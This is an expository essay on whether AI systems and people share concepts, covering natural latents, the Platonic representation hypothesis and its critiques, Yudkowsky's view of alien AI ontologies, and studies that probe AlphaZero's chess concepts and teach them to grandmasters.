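According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the categories agents use depend mostly on the world. Most systems, on this view, are like the door described earlier, whose individual atoms make no difference to someone across the room. Only a small summary of a system's detail matters far away from it, and many kinds of agent would settle on the same summaries because they need them for prediction.

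Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent's category is sure to survive translation into another agent's terms. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the illness behind a set of symptoms. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ. Λ mediates between the parts if, for someone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other:

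P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

Λ is redundant if X₁ alone is enough to work it out, and so is X₂ alone. A natural latent meets both conditions.

Suppose a keeper finds two trays of seedlings grown from one unlabelled packet of either tomato or basil seeds. Anyone can recognise the species from a single tray, but the number of leaves varies by chance from tray to tray.

| Possible latent | Explains everything the trays have in common? | Can be read from either tray alone? |
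|---|---|---|
| Species | Yes | Yes |
| Species, plus the first tray's leaf count | Yes | No |
| No latent at all | No | Yes, trivially |

Species is the natural latent here. But suppose a cold night may have stunted both trays. Each tray's leaf count now carries information about the other's even when the species is known, so species no longer explains everything the trays share. Adding the cold night to the latent fixes that, but one tray's leaf count may not be enough to tell whether the night was cold. So there may be no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to meet the conditions only approximately.

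Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations using different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, anyone who knows the value of Bob's can work out Alice's from it. No other kind of latent guarantees this. Bob might have no concept of species and explain the trays by memorising either the first or the second, leaf by leaf. Alice's category can be recovered in both cases only if each tray alone reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

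The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only roughly. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The same side nearly always comes up more often in the second batch, so seeing that batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side did in the first. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the side Carol noted.

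The theorem assumes that the agents give the observations the same probabilities, that they divide the world into the same two parts, and that each agent's latent explains the connection between those parts. The second assumption is a strong one for agents with different senses, since one of them might not see two trays at all. The conclusion is also about what Bob could work out, which may differ from what he uses. For example, an AI that modelled the greenhouse as quantum fields would satisfy the theorem without ever using the concept of basil.

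Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal reasons to expect different minds to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between two parts of a system, so it suits an agent with limited memory. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from either part alone, so it suits an agent that can't rely on any single input. Extra capacity weakens the first reason but not the second, because even a very capable agent can lose a sensor.

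### The same greenhouse with different goals

Critics of the hypothesis object that agents share categories only when they are already alike. A blind machine that weighs tomatoes can't form the category "red". Even agents with identical senses may divide things differently if they have different goals. Suppose two robots tend the same bench of pots. One aims to grow heavy fruit, so it sorts the pots into sunny and shaded. The other aims to make the bench look full from the path, so it sorts them into front row and back rows. Neither has any use for the other's categories. A robot with enough memory could learn the right treatment for each pot without grouping them. Similarly, Nayebi's result that agents sort their histories alike applies only to agents that face the same tests.

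Defenders can make the weaker claim that the world contains a limited set of useful categories, and that an agent's goals and senses determine which of them it uses. Each robot could still learn the other's categories, and would need to if it had to predict where the other was about to reach. If the weaker claim is right, a powerful system may think in unfamiliar categories, but people could learn them.

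Wentworth concedes that an AI with a huge amount of hardware might use brute force to handle abstractions that can't fit in a human brain, much as a phone could store a table of greenhouse rules that nobody could memorise. The hypothesis implies, however, that rules with too little pattern for people to learn are seldom useful.

### Yudkowsky's expectation of alien categories

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, expects much larger differences. In a passage from his list of dangers, which Wentworth quotes in the post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he calls AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and says that whatever goes on inside GPT-3 would probably not translate well into human thinking. Wentworth concludes that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, and thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky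 is right.

In his own, more qualified reply under the post, Yudkowsky expects an AI's ontology to have "some noticeable alignments to human ontology" on purely predictive matters, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in it. He expects a worse match for concepts about what the agent can do, and the worst match for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings.

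Yudkowsky gives "easy to understand" as an example of a reflective concept, one that depends on human minds as well as on the thing being described. People find something easy when it takes them little effort. An AI might have no general notion of effort and instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky also regards human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) as heavily reflective.

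This position is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Any observer can identify the species in two seedling trays, but nothing in the trays determines what counts as easy. Yudkowsky also thinks more of his disagreement with Wentworth is over a separate question, whether builders could reliably make an AI pursue a chosen aim even if its ontology contained the right concept.

Other commenters under the post doubt that the gap would be so wide. One argues that people are enough like goal-seekers that an efficient model of their behaviour would include their values as fairly explicit variables. Another points out that an AI with entirely foreign concepts couldn't understand human science books and would have to rediscover physics from scratch. These replies make a complete failure of translation unlikely for any system that learns from people, but they give less reason to think the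 system would use human categories in its own decisions.

### Do AI models grow more alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They compared 78 vision models and found that the models that could do more tasks represented pictures in more similar ways. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed its nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then counted how many the two lists shared.

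Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten neighbours, this means the two models' lists shared an average of 1.6. That is far above chance, since unrelated models would share about 0.1 if there were 1,024 pictures to choose from. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

They give several reasons to expect convergence. A network that has to do more tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best of them, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also show mathematically how pictures and text could lead to the same place. Certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up treating a and b as similar to the degree

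log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

plus a constant. If frost and wilting each occur on one day in ten, and both occur on one day in 25, they coincide four times as often as chance would predict, which gives a similarity of 2 bits. Unrelated events get 0. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these numbers would be the same for pictures as for text, and both networks would learn the same similarities.

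Real captions omit most details of a scene. "A plant on a bench" fits thousands of photographs, and Huh and colleagues found that longer captions brought the models closer together. They accept that models with different information can't fully converge, which concedes part of the objection about senses. They also doubt that special-purpose systems will converge, and suspect that some of the trend reflects researchers' preference for humanlike AI.

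In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some standard measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which creates more accidental agreement. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more pairs. Doubling the depth of two networks from 24 layers each to 48 raises the number of pairs from 576 to 2,304.

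To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and measured the similarity each time. They counted only similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeded. For example, if the raw score is 0.52 and the threshold is 0.40, the score exceeds the threshold by 0.12 out of a possible 0.60, so the corrected score is 0.20. They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models and checked how strongly each measure of similarity still rose with the language model's ability.

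| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall arrangement of all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after aligning the two | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close to which | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models increasingly place the same things near each other, such as a picture of a tomato and a picture of a pepper, but there is little sign that the distances between things or their overall arrangement also become more alike across models. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian version of the hypothesis. It suggests that models may come to share small groupings of similar things without sharing the larger scheme that relates those groupings.

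This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the overall trend may disappear because of how the method corrects for picking the best pair of layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between local and global agreement hard to interpret.

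*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It examined language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were alike mainly in how they process their input, and most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained networks with random settings were more similar to one another than trained networks were. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data statistics.

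Shared data are the main obstacle to drawing conclusions about categories from these comparisons. A vision model and a language model learn from different files, but people took the photographs and wrote the sentences, and people photograph and write about things they have categories for. The models' agreement could therefore come from human habits as easily as from the world. Comparisons between models and brains have the same problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if the hypothesis is true and brains share the same representation of reality, whatever makes models converge should also make them more like brains. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found such a resemblance, but one of those studies showed that the training data strongly influenced it.

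Some philosophical critics accept much of the reported agreement between models but reject the conclusion that models are converging on reality. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence as a probability distribution over events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such a distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge towards it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts the more modest claim that models converge on a statistical model of whatever generates their data, but warns that the apparent agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations. This warning matters more here, because two minds could share a category whether or not it represented reality accurately.

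Researchers have also looked mostly at pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to start departing from human ones when it comes to action, so most of the existing evidence comes from the area where he and Wentworth disagree least.

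### Chess concepts without human games

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so any human category inside it can't have come from human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used simple probes and found many such categories, including whether the player is in check and whether the player can capture the opponent's queen. They also worked out how much each kind of piece contributed to AlphaZero's judgement of a position. After 128,000 training steps, these contributions were close to the conventional piece values. AlphaZero's judgement came to depend on the worth of pieces first, and later on subtler matters such as king safety.

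The AlphaZero result is better evidence for shared categories than the comparisons of vision and language models because it rules out shared data as the explanation, but shared goals could still explain it. AlphaZero and human players use the same board and rules, and both play to win, so one would expect this result even if goals largely determine categories.

The match with human concepts was also incomplete. As AlphaZero grew stronger, a conventional chess engine's measure of threats first became easier to find in its network and then harder. When McGrath and colleagues broke the network's activity into recurring patterns without looking for any particular concept, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Separate training runs didn't all settle on the same openings either. In one well-known position, two runs gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and two others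 gave a similar probability to a different reply. Human experts consider the two replies equally good, so neither may be better.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether people could learn concepts that AlphaZero had and they lacked. They worked as follows:

1. They took positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which should involve advanced ideas.
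2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected, and found a direction in the network's activity that was stronger in the chosen line. They treated each such direction as a concept.
3. They tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, and discarded concepts that failed this filter.
4. They kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games.
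5. They gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, puzzles based on the surviving concepts. The grandmasters then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's pawns. This lets it later trade its queen for a knight and a bishop, which breaks a basic rule against trading valuable pieces for less valuable ones. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move.

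| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25% of puzzles correct to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, but those counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 when it is calculated from the variation across concepts, so the gain is less certain than the reported figure suggests. Answers counted as correct if they agreed with AlphaZero, and no comparison group studied unrelated solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, and they call the study a proof of concept.

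The result is some evidence that people can learn a powerful system's unfamiliar categories, but it covers only the concepts that passed two filters. A teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts, and a novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000. Many of the removed concepts may have been familiar ideas or patterns that applied to a single position. Some may have been useful to AlphaZero but too complicated for anyone to learn from a few examples, and there is no way to tell from the study how many.

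An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn, which involves gaining space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the solutions, but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else. They evidently saw the idea but gave it less weight than AlphaZero did.
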